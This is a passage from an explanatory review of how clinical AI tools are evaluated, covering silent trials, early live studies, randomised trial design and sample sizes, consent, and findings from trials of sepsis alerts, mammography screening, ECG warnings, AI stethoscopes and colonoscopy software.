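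At noon, however, the investigators could not have known that the alert was correct. About 70% of the patients the hypothetical sepsis alert flags don't have sepsis, and a model that has never run on live data may do far worse. If the investigators relayed every alert, they would be using an untested system on patients, which the silent trial is meant to avoid. The patient who died got the same care as if there had been no trial. It is hard to see how the investigators wronged that patient, provided that they really didn't know whether the model worked.

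That justification weakens as the results come in. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related practice, withholding an established risk score from some patients. It argues that doctors are obliged to consider a sufficiently accurate score once one is available, and that if withholding it could seriously harm patients, even their consent may not make this acceptable. Nobody has reason to trust the model when a silent trial begins, but by the end of a successful trial they do, and withholding its output is then close to withholding an established score. Investigators should therefore set an end date and end the silent phase once the model has met its standard.

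The duty to speak up is stronger for slow diseases, because a late warning can still help. Under Bramley and colleagues' assumptions, about 138 people in their silent trial had a detectable lung cancer, and the software would have prioritised about 132 of them. Clinicians had access to the X-rays as usual and presumably found most of these cancers. If they missed one that the software had marked, a phone call weeks later might have saved the patient's life. But the team anonymised the data before analysing them, which protected patients' privacy and made such a call much harder.

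A hospital could instead keep a protected link to patients' identities and ask an independent radiologist to check X-rays on which the software and the original report disagree. Checking every disagreement would be expensive, since the software prioritised nearly 3,000 X-rays, but the radiologist could start with the most suspicious findings, such as a solitary mass. If the radiologist also sees a mass, a doctor has now made a finding about a living patient, and the patient's own doctor should hear about it however unreliable the software turns out to be.

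If a trainee in the Toronto trial examines a child and thinks the child is deteriorating, the trainee should call for help, as any colleague would, and the researchers should record it. If the child looks well and only the model's score is high, the trainee should normally not mention the score, because reporting it would turn the trial into an unplanned test of the model on patients.

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), by Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, an expert panelist raises a similar question about a live trial of eye screening in children. The panelist asks whether researchers may "just sit back and watch" to see which children with a positive result go to a specialist, or must make appointments for those who don't. Families in that trial can at least act on the result, but patients in a silent trial don't know the result exists, so any follow-up depends entirely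 on the investigators.

Ethics boards could require a plan for these cases before they waive consent. An American board already set a related condition for the study in *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, requiring the researchers to give patients further information about their participation "when appropriate". Informing a patient would clearly be appropriate if only the hidden model and a second radiologist had detected their tumor.

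## Early live studies and randomised trials: how they work and what they can show

The usual next step after a successful silent trial is an early live study, in which a small group of clinicians see the model's output and may act on it, so the model's mistakes can now harm patients.

### What a small live study can find out

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare early live studies to the first two phases of drug testing, which come before large trials of whether a drug works. Researchers check on a small scale whether the system is safe and looks useful. They also study how people work with it, so they can fix problems before a larger trial.

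Suppose a hospital turns on the hypothetical sepsis alert in one ward for two months. The ward treats 400 patients in that time, 20 of them with sepsis. The alert flags 16 of the patients with sepsis and 38 of the others. With only 54 alerts, researchers can follow up every one. They can find out who received the alerts, how soon someone examined each patient and why nurses dismissed some of them. They might discover that the alerts go to a phone that nobody carries at night.

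This study is far too small to show whether the alert saves lives, since the alert would prevent only about 0.14 deaths among 20 sepsis patients. Even the estimate of how often clinicians act on the alert would be uncertain. Without the alert, clinicians would have missed sepsis in about 8 of the 16 correctly flagged patients. If they acted on 5 of those 8 alerts, the 95% interval for the response rate would run from 24% to 91%. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If no harm occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, so after 54 harmless alerts, researchers couldn't rule out that one alert in 18 causes serious harm.

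Vasey and colleagues consulted 151 experts from 18 countries to produce DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early live studies. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. According to the copy of the checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe current practice, the intended patients and users, the system's planned place in care and its potential effect on patients. One item covers learning curves, meaning how users' performance changes with practice. Researchers who didn't study this can satisfy the item by saying so and explaining why.

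DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional because a study this small can rarely measure a difference in outcomes. Developers may change the system during the study, for example by raising the alert's threshold after two weeks, if they do so safely and report it. Vasey and colleagues considered an item on clinicians' trust in the system but left it out because there is no accepted way to measure trust. They also warn that a study can satisfy the whole checklist and still have poor methods.

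### What randomisation adds

If sepsis deaths fell from 20% to 18% after a hospital turned on the alert, the cause might be the alert, a milder flu season or extra nurses. Unlike a study of old records, a randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets care with the alert. Both groups go through the same flu season, and they differ only by chance at the start, even in characteristics that nobody records, such as the colour and breathing that doctors use to judge how sick someone is.

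A randomised trial measures the effect of having the system, which depends on every step between the model's output and the patient's outcome. Researchers use intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including patients whose doctors ignored the alert. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, use Google's eye screening in Thailand to explain the danger of leaving patients out. If the screening had been a trial that counted only patients whose photographs the software accepted, the AI group would have contained too many people from well-equipped clinics, who were probably also richer.

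### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to physicians and then randomising each physician's patients, so that every physician treats some patients with the system and some without. Researchers could instead randomise the physicians, so that some use the system for all their patients and the rest for none, but when few physicians take part, the two groups can differ in seniority by chance. Several of the early trials that Genin and Grote reviewed had only four to eight clinicians. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two equal groups, there is a 10% chance that all the seniors end up in the same group.

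Such an imbalance matters because the effect of AI can depend on the clinician's experience. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote cite, AI advice substantially helped less experienced dermatologists. Experienced ones gained little, and they did worse with the AI when they had been confident of their own diagnosis.

The main weakness of randomising patients is contamination, which occurs when the system also changes care in the comparison group. A doctor who has learned from the alerts to suspect sepsis sooner may do so for every patient, and the trial will then underestimate the benefit. If a quarter of the benefit spreads to the comparison group, researchers need about 1.8 times as many patients to detect the smaller difference between the groups.

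Researchers can avoid most contamination by randomising whole wards or clinics, known as clusters. In one version, the stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the system and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Researchers compare each clinic with its own past and with clinics that haven't switched yet, which lets them separate the system's effect from general trends. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) consider this design useful for complex systems that hospitals can't introduce everywhere at once. Manz and colleagues used it to test whether predictions of death, combined with prompts to clinicians, led to more conversations with cancer patients about their goals for care.

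Every clinic eventually gets the system, which supporters see as an advantage. But the researchers have to plan that before they know whether the system works, so they should also agree in advance on which results would make them stop the rollout.

### How many patients the sepsis alert would need

In the sepsis example, 100 out of 500 patients with sepsis die without the alert and 96.4 die with it, so mortality falls from 20% to about 19.3% (19.28% before rounding). Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. If they randomise individual patients, the number they need in each group, or arm, is:

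Patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two arms, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The trial would need about 48,000 sepsis patients per arm. Since 5% of the hospital's patients have sepsis, it would have to cover about 960,000 patients in each arm.

Randomising wards takes even more, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be similar. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. If each cluster has m patients, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

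Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 sepsis patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, so the trial needs about 95,000 sepsis patients per arm, from 950 wards. Running the trial for longer would reduce the number of wards needed, but only to about 480 per arm, because a ward never provides more information than 1 ÷ ρ, or 100, independent patients would.

In this example, randomising patients requires a smaller trial than randomising wards if less than about 29% of the benefit spreads to the comparison group. Researchers might still randomise wards, because this contamination makes the benefit look smaller than it is, while randomising wards mostly makes the estimate less precise.

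A much smaller trial would provide little evidence about whether the alert affects mortality. With 1,000 sepsis patients per arm, a measured fall in mortality of 0.7 percentage points would have a 95% interval from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 2.8. Researchers could accurately report no significant effect on mortality, but some readers would wrongly take this as evidence that the alert makes no difference.

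### Choosing an outcome

A trial that measures a process outcome, such as prompt treatment, can require far fewer patients. Suppose clinicians promptly treat 50% of sepsis patients when they have no alert. With the alert, they also promptly treat the 120 patients whose sepsis they would otherwise have missed, which raises the share to 74%.

| Outcome | Without the alert | With the alert | Patients per arm |
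|---|---|---|---|
| Death among all sepsis patients, randomised by ward | 20% | 19.28% | 95,000 |
| Death among all sepsis patients, randomised individually | 20% | 19.28% | 48,000 |
| Death among correctly flagged patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed | 20% | 18.2% | 7,500 |
| Prompt treatment of all sepsis patients, randomised individually | 50% | 74% | 60 |

Mortality is hard to use as an outcome here because the alert changes nothing for 380 of every 500 sepsis patients. The trial in the third row would leave out most of these 380 by randomising patients when the alert fires, and only if nobody has started treatment. The model would run silently for the comparison group. Researchers would still have to monitor about 375,000 hospital patients per arm to find 7,500 who qualify.

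An alert can prompt the orders that define sepsis in the records, so doctors who don't know which group a patient was in should decide afterwards who really had it. Suppose the alert adds 20 mild cases to the count, all of whom would have survived anyway. Mortality among recorded cases then falls from 20% (100 in 500) to 19.2% (100 in 520) without anyone benefiting. That fall is slightly larger than the one expected from the alert's real benefit.

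One hospital could complete the trial of prompt treatment within weeks, but the trial would not show whether earlier treatment saves lives. The case for the alert would also depend on other evidence that it does. The researchers should count how many patients without sepsis get antibiotics because of a false alarm. Genin and Grote raise a similar concern about trials of AI in colonoscopy, where the AI helped doctors find more small polyps. It is debatable whether finding these polyps helps prevent cancer, and treating them can cause harm.

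Some systems are meant to save work without harming patients. If a hospital wanted to replace nurses' routine sepsis checks with the alert, it would need a non-inferiority trial. Researchers set a margin beforehand, the largest increase in harm they would accept, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below it. With a margin of two percentage points, this trial would need about 6,300 sepsis patients per arm. That margin would still allow nearly 10 extra deaths per 500 patients, almost three times the number the alert was expected to avert. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Trial Factors Associated With Completion of Clinical Trials Evaluating AI*, argue that researchers should consistently justify the sample size of such trials. Researchers should justify the margin just as carefully.

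A good average result can also hide harm to some patients. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of the patients takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups in which there is no real effect, they have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding. They should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance. Fosset and colleagues suggest adding records from other hospitals when a trial has too few patients of one kind. In their example, older patients make up 12% of a trial at an academic center and 35% of patients at two community hospitals that use the same model. Adding those hospitals' records could give a more precise estimate, but it would bring back the risk of confounding that randomisation removes.

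### Competition, novelty and sham alerts

Doctors in a trial usually know whether they have the AI system, and this can change how they work. Genin and Grote describe the "John Henry effect", named after the railroad worker in American folklore who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill. Doctors in the comparison group might try especially hard to show that they don't need the software, which would make the software look less useful than it is.

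Pu Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such effects in a 2020 colonoscopy trial by building a sham system that marked bubbles, feces and wrinkles in the bowel lining instead of polyps. A second doctor watched the output of the real or sham system and pointed out each mark with a laser, so the doctor performing the colonoscopy didn't know which system was running. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared AI help with deliberate distraction, which could exaggerate the benefit and exposed patients to unnecessary risk. They suggest that a human expert in another room could produce the alerts for the comparison group, while a third group gets ordinary care.

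Clinicians also need time to learn what a system does well, and later they may ignore it or rely on it too much. Genin and Grote therefore want trials to last more than a few weeks and to track how the effect changes. A trial of prompt sepsis treatment with 60 patients per arm could end before any of this happens, which is a good reason to run it longer than the sample-size formula requires.

### Describing the system

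To apply a trial's results, readers need to know exactly what the researchers tested. Two guidelines from 2020 extend older reporting standards to AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before the trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. According to Fosset and colleagues, a protocol that follows SPIRIT-AI specifies the model version, update procedures, human oversight and data handling.

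*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general CONSORT standard. Researchers should state which version of the AI system they used, how they integrated it into the trial setting, what skills users needed and how people interacted with it. They should also analyze the system's errors and report the criteria for including data, as well as those for including patients. In a trial of eye screening, for example, researchers would have to report if they excluded blurred photographs.

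### Equipoise, consent and fairness

In a randomised trial, researchers use the system in the care of some patients and withhold it from others. The usual justification is equipoise, which is uncertainty among experts about which group will do better. Experts can agree that a model is accurate and still not know whether patients do better when doctors see its output. While they don't know, it is fair to assign patients by chance, though a developer whose model has an AUROC of 0.9 may think that the comparison group is missing out.

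Equipoise can end if early results show a clear benefit or if doctors start following dangerous advice. Fosset and colleagues note that it is also hard to maintain when developers update the model during the trial. Equipoise can't justify the sham colonoscopy alerts, because nobody thought distracting the doctor might be good for the patient.

If researchers randomise patients, they can often ask each one for consent first. If they randomise wards, a patient who refuses may still be on a ward where the alert affects how staff work, so an ethics board may accept a public notice instead. Vasey and colleagues add that clinicians are participants too, because researchers collect data about their decisions.

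Patients who sign a consent form may still learn little about the AI. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the forms from 114 trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The type of AI or its use was missing from 58% of the forms, compared with 30% of the trials' registry entries. Of the forms, 18% listed no risks and 37% stated that there were no additional risks. Only 14% were both short enough to read in about 10 minutes and no harder than a first-year college text. Almost half didn't explain what would happen to the data of patients who withdrew.

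Patients may have signed later versions of these forms, and staff may have explained more in person. The 58% figure also combines two kinds of information that aren't equally important. Most patients have little use for knowing whether a program is a neural network, but they need to know whether it will influence their treatment. Su and colleagues propose that researchers should at least have to explain the AI's role and how far its output determines care, and give risks as much prominence as benefits. The team also found that the forms for riskier trials were no easier to read, but they rated only three trials as high-risk, so this is weak evidence about the most dangerous ones.

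The choice of participants can also make a trial unfair. If researchers exclude people with incomplete records or poor images, they won't learn whether the system would help those patients, who may already have the least access to care. Similarly, a trial at well-staffed academic hospitals won't show whether the system would help patients at small hospitals. The CONSORT-AI item on data criteria lets readers see which patients were excluded because of their data, but researchers have to design the trial differently to include them.

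### When models change faster than trials finish

Fosset and colleagues argue that traditional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI. A trial often takes several years from design to published results, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Medical practice changes too. In 2016, international experts adopted a new definition of sepsis, and Fosset and colleagues believe that a trial in progress during such a change would face "catastrophic confounding".

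The objection about changing definitions is overstated, because a new definition reaches both arms of a trial at the same time and so doesn't favor either one. Researchers can also still count deaths. If the alert works better under one definition than the other, the trial's result is an average of the two effects. The argument about outdated models is stronger, especially when a new version works very differently from the old one. If the developer has only recalibrated the scores, a trial of the earlier version is still informative.

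Trials also fail for more ordinary reasons. Chen and colleagues compared 485 completed AI trials with 51 that researchers had withdrawn, suspended or terminated. Twenty-two of the 51 stopped for administrative reasons such as logistics or funding, 13 because they recruited too few patients, and only three because of poor interim results. An outdated model wasn't among the main reasons, though the study classed the reasons for 12 trials as "other".

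Fosset and colleagues still want trials before hospitals adopt new or high-risk models. They suggest adapting the platform trial, in which researchers test several treatments under one protocol and add or drop them as results come in. Each new version of a model could become a new arm, and researchers could retire the old ones. But every version needs enough patients of its own. Dividing the 48,000 patients in the sepsis trial's alert arm equally among four versions, each with its own comparison patients from the same period, would double the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect for any one version. Platform trials are therefore more promising for process outcomes than for small effects on mortality.

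Developers can also plan updates in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA, which describes the changes they intend to make to a device. Fosset and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that becomes less reliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off alerts for that group, and engineers recalibrate the model and run it silently for seven days before turning the alerts back on. A week is long enough to check that the data arrive correctly, but few hospitals would see enough older patients with sepsis in that time to measure accuracy. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, warns that updating an algorithm during a trial can endanger patients if nobody has validated the new version.

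Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that freezing a model is a poor fit for large language models, which can keep learning from new data and from their users. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which the model continues to change in use while the hospital monitors patients' outcomes. This tests the whole system, including its users, its interface and the process for updating it. They expect less benefit from this approach in image-based diagnosis, and they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robots and fully autonomous systems.

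Early drug trials that use each patient's results to decide how to treat the next have been cited as a precedent for dynamic deployment. The comparison is imperfect, because in those trials the rule for assigning treatments changes but the drugs stay the same. In dynamic deployment, the AI system being tested changes as well.

Rosenthal and colleagues would allow dynamic deployment with or without a comparison group. Without one, a hospital can't easily tell whether worse outcomes come from the system or from sicker patients. They regard a gradual decline in performance measures as a clear sign that the system isn't working well. But a useful alert can also appear to lose accuracy, as in the earlier blood pressure example, and retraining could then turn it off for the patients it helps.

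Researchers could use a randomised comparison group to test whether patients do better under a system that keeps changing than under ordinary care. The trial would test the software together with the process for updating it, so another hospital would need to copy both to expect the same result.

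## What completed trials have found

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult in two large studies, one of clinicians' errors and one of patients' outcomes. Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, and gives a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

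### Fewer errors at Penda's clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had it then checked the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

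When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement like this would usually make a real effect look smaller. A more serious problem is that the doctors judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-authored it.

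The tool did little until Penda pressed clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from over a third to 20%, while the share stayed at about 40% for clinicians without the tool.

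Penda knew the second figure because it ran the tool silently for the comparison group. This led to a case of the dilemma that silent trials can create. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the tool logged several red warnings that the clinician couldn't see. But almost half of all visits in that group triggered a red warning at the start, so a warning alone was weak evidence of danger. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen levels died although the tool had recommended oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen it.

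The study found no clear effect on how patients felt. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.234). Penda had these answers for fewer than 40% of patients. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones.

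### The trial of patients' outcomes

Penda's clinics then took part in a trial to test whether a nearly identical tool helps patients, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

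Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08.

The raw percentages and the adjusted ratio probably point in different directions because the two groups attended different clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, who didn't all work at the same sites or see the same number of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. In this invented example, the tool prevents a quarter of failures at both clinics:

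| Clinic | Tool | Patients | Treatment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3,000 | 90 (3%) |
| A | No | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |
| B | Yes | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| B | No | 3,000 | 40 (1.3%) |

Overall, treatment fails for 2.5% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, because most patients in the first group attend clinic A, where failure is more common anyway. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, so their ratio is a better guide than the raw percentages. They estimated that the tool did better at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

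The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Under their own assumptions about clustering, detecting a 23% reduction would take about 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as they enrolled. The trial didn't show a reduction, but it didn't rule out a worthwhile one, so the abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is too strong.

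The same caution applies to safety. The investigators attributed no serious harm to the tool, and 14 patients with it died or went to hospital, compared with 17 without it. But the result is also statistically compatible with nearly double the odds of these outcomes with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients.

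### Why better decisions didn't clearly help patients

Clinicians in the second study also seemed to make better decisions. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan if the clinician had used the tool. As in the first study, though, the panel was rating notes. The researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

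Clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda's coaching had greatly improved responses in the first study, but Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions.

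Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Correcting an unnecessary prescription for a cold improves care but doesn't change whether the patient is well two weeks later. The trial excluded people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, some of whom might have benefited more from a warning.

The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who used it gradually triggered fewer red warnings, which suggests they were learning from it. The second study began in the same network four days after the first ended. Any clinicians who had used the tool and then joined the comparison group would have kept what they had learned, making the tool look less useful.

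GPT-4o is now an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues regard their result as specific to that version. A newer model would probably give better advice, and clinicians might trust it more. But if most of the warnings were already right, better advice alone can't solve the problem of clinicians not acting on it. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding installation and maintenance, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

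### Breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden gives stronger evidence that AI can improve a medical service. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The score determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women to this system or to standard reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

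The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared after the mammogram. The table combines the final results with the cancer detection rates in *Augmentation or erosion?*:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
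|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In this non-inferiority trial, the researchers had agreed to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system passed by a small margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference of 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it could easily be due to chance. The interval cancers in the AI group were also less often large or aggressive, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues only described those differences and didn't test them.

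The 29% increase in cancers found at screening is a clearer result because it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to say whether finding the extra cancers helped the women. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), and treating them does harm without any benefit. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. They may have been dangerous cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found later, or harmless ones.

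The higher sensitivity can't settle this, because every overdiagnosed cancer raises it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

There is a case for using the system even without the extra cancers it found, because it reduced the number of readings by 44% with no increase in false alarms and an interval cancer rate within the agreed limit. Fewer readings are valuable in a country with too few breast radiologists. Health services with different screening intervals, or with only one radiologist reading each mammogram, would need their own evidence.

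### A warning that may have reduced deaths

Very few trials have tested whether AI reduces deaths. *When medical AI is lifesaving* (Topol, 2024) reports that none of 88 earlier randomised trials had used deaths as the main outcome. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that did, which randomised 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. The software used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate each patient's risk of dying. If a patient in the intervention group had a high-risk ECG, the software sent the physician a warning.

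Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The best estimate is about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from about 13 fewer to almost no difference. For comparison, the hypothetical sepsis alert averts 0.36 deaths per 1,000 patients.

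Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the comparison group. Because Lin and colleagues randomised patients rather than physicians, the warnings may also have influenced care in the comparison group, making the benefit look smaller than it was.

Still, the result needs confirmation. The software predicts death from many causes, including cancer and sepsis, so a physician learns from a warning that a patient is in danger but not what to treat. Lin and colleagues say that they can't yet fully explain how the warnings reduced deaths. Among high-risk patients, the rate of death from heart disease was 0.2% with the warnings and 2.4% without them. A reduction of more than 90% is hard to believe, and it depends on few deaths, roughly 2 with the warnings and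 19 without them if about a tenth of the patients were high-risk. Many of the researchers could also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

Another trial of AI and ECGs, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), found no effect on deaths. Its software looked for hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat. Among hospital patients, 4.3% died in the intervention group and 4.5% in the comparison group, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.84 to 1.17). The software also didn't change how many patients had an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan doctors use to confirm the problem, and without more scans it had little chance of saving lives. This trial doesn't contradict the result of Lin and colleagues, because its software had a different purpose and deaths were only a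 secondary outcome.

Trials have more consistently found that such software helps doctors detect heart problems. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2026) combined three trials and found 36% more new diagnoses of weak hearts with the software. AI can also speed up treatment. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which software looked for signs of a major heart attack. For patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. Faster treatment is a process outcome, but it is closer to a benefit for patients than a higher detection rate is, because heart muscle dies while the artery is blocked.

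### The AI stethoscope in British general practice

A tool can also fail to help because hardly anyone uses it. The TRICORDER trial tested a digital stethoscope with software that detects heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that researchers randomised 205 British general practices. The 96 practices given stethoscopes and training had about 702,000 patients, and the 109 that continued as usual had about 851,000. According to the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, clinicians could use the stethoscope whenever they chose. The two main outcomes were the rate of new heart failure diagnoses and how many of those diagnoses came from hospital admissions rather than community care.

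After a year, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). The place of diagnosis didn't differ significantly either. The 972 users at practices with the stethoscope recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each over the year.

Patients whom clinicians examined with the AI stethoscope had higher rates of diagnosis. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* attributes the lack of an overall effect mainly to inconsistent use, and reports that the technology detected disease faster and more often when doctors used it as intended. Low use is a good explanation for the overall result, but the higher rate among examined patients isn't a randomised result. Clinicians presumably used the stethoscope on people they already suspected of having heart disease, such as those with breathlessness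 or swollen legs, and many of these people would have received a diagnosis anyway. The study randomised practices partly to avoid this problem, which is known as confounding by indication.

According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2026), early news reports about the stethoscope were based on a conference presentation and came out before the full paper. Readers who saw only those reports could have missed that the randomised comparison showed no increase in diagnoses.

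A smaller trial in Nigeria had a better result with an AI stethoscope and ECG. It compared AI-guided screening with usual care for 1,232 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, doctors detected a weak heart in 4.1% of the screened women and 2.0% of those given usual care. This trial tested a screening programme. A health service deciding whether to buy stethoscopes for its clinics also needs evidence like that from TRICORDER, which tested whether making a device available was enough.

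### Colonoscopy and treatment advice

Many trials have tested software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which the share with a detected adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. The increase was mainly in growths smaller than 10 mm. A later review combined 21 colonoscopy trials and found no significant increase in detection of advanced adenomas, which matter most for preventing cancer.

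Routine use may cause harm that short trials don't detect. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a study of doctors who had begun using such software regularly. In colonoscopies done without it, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have become less skilled at searching for themselves. But the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomise anyone, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it could also distort future trials. Doctors who have come to depend on the software would do worse in a comparison group without it, making the software look more useful than it was when they first adopted it.

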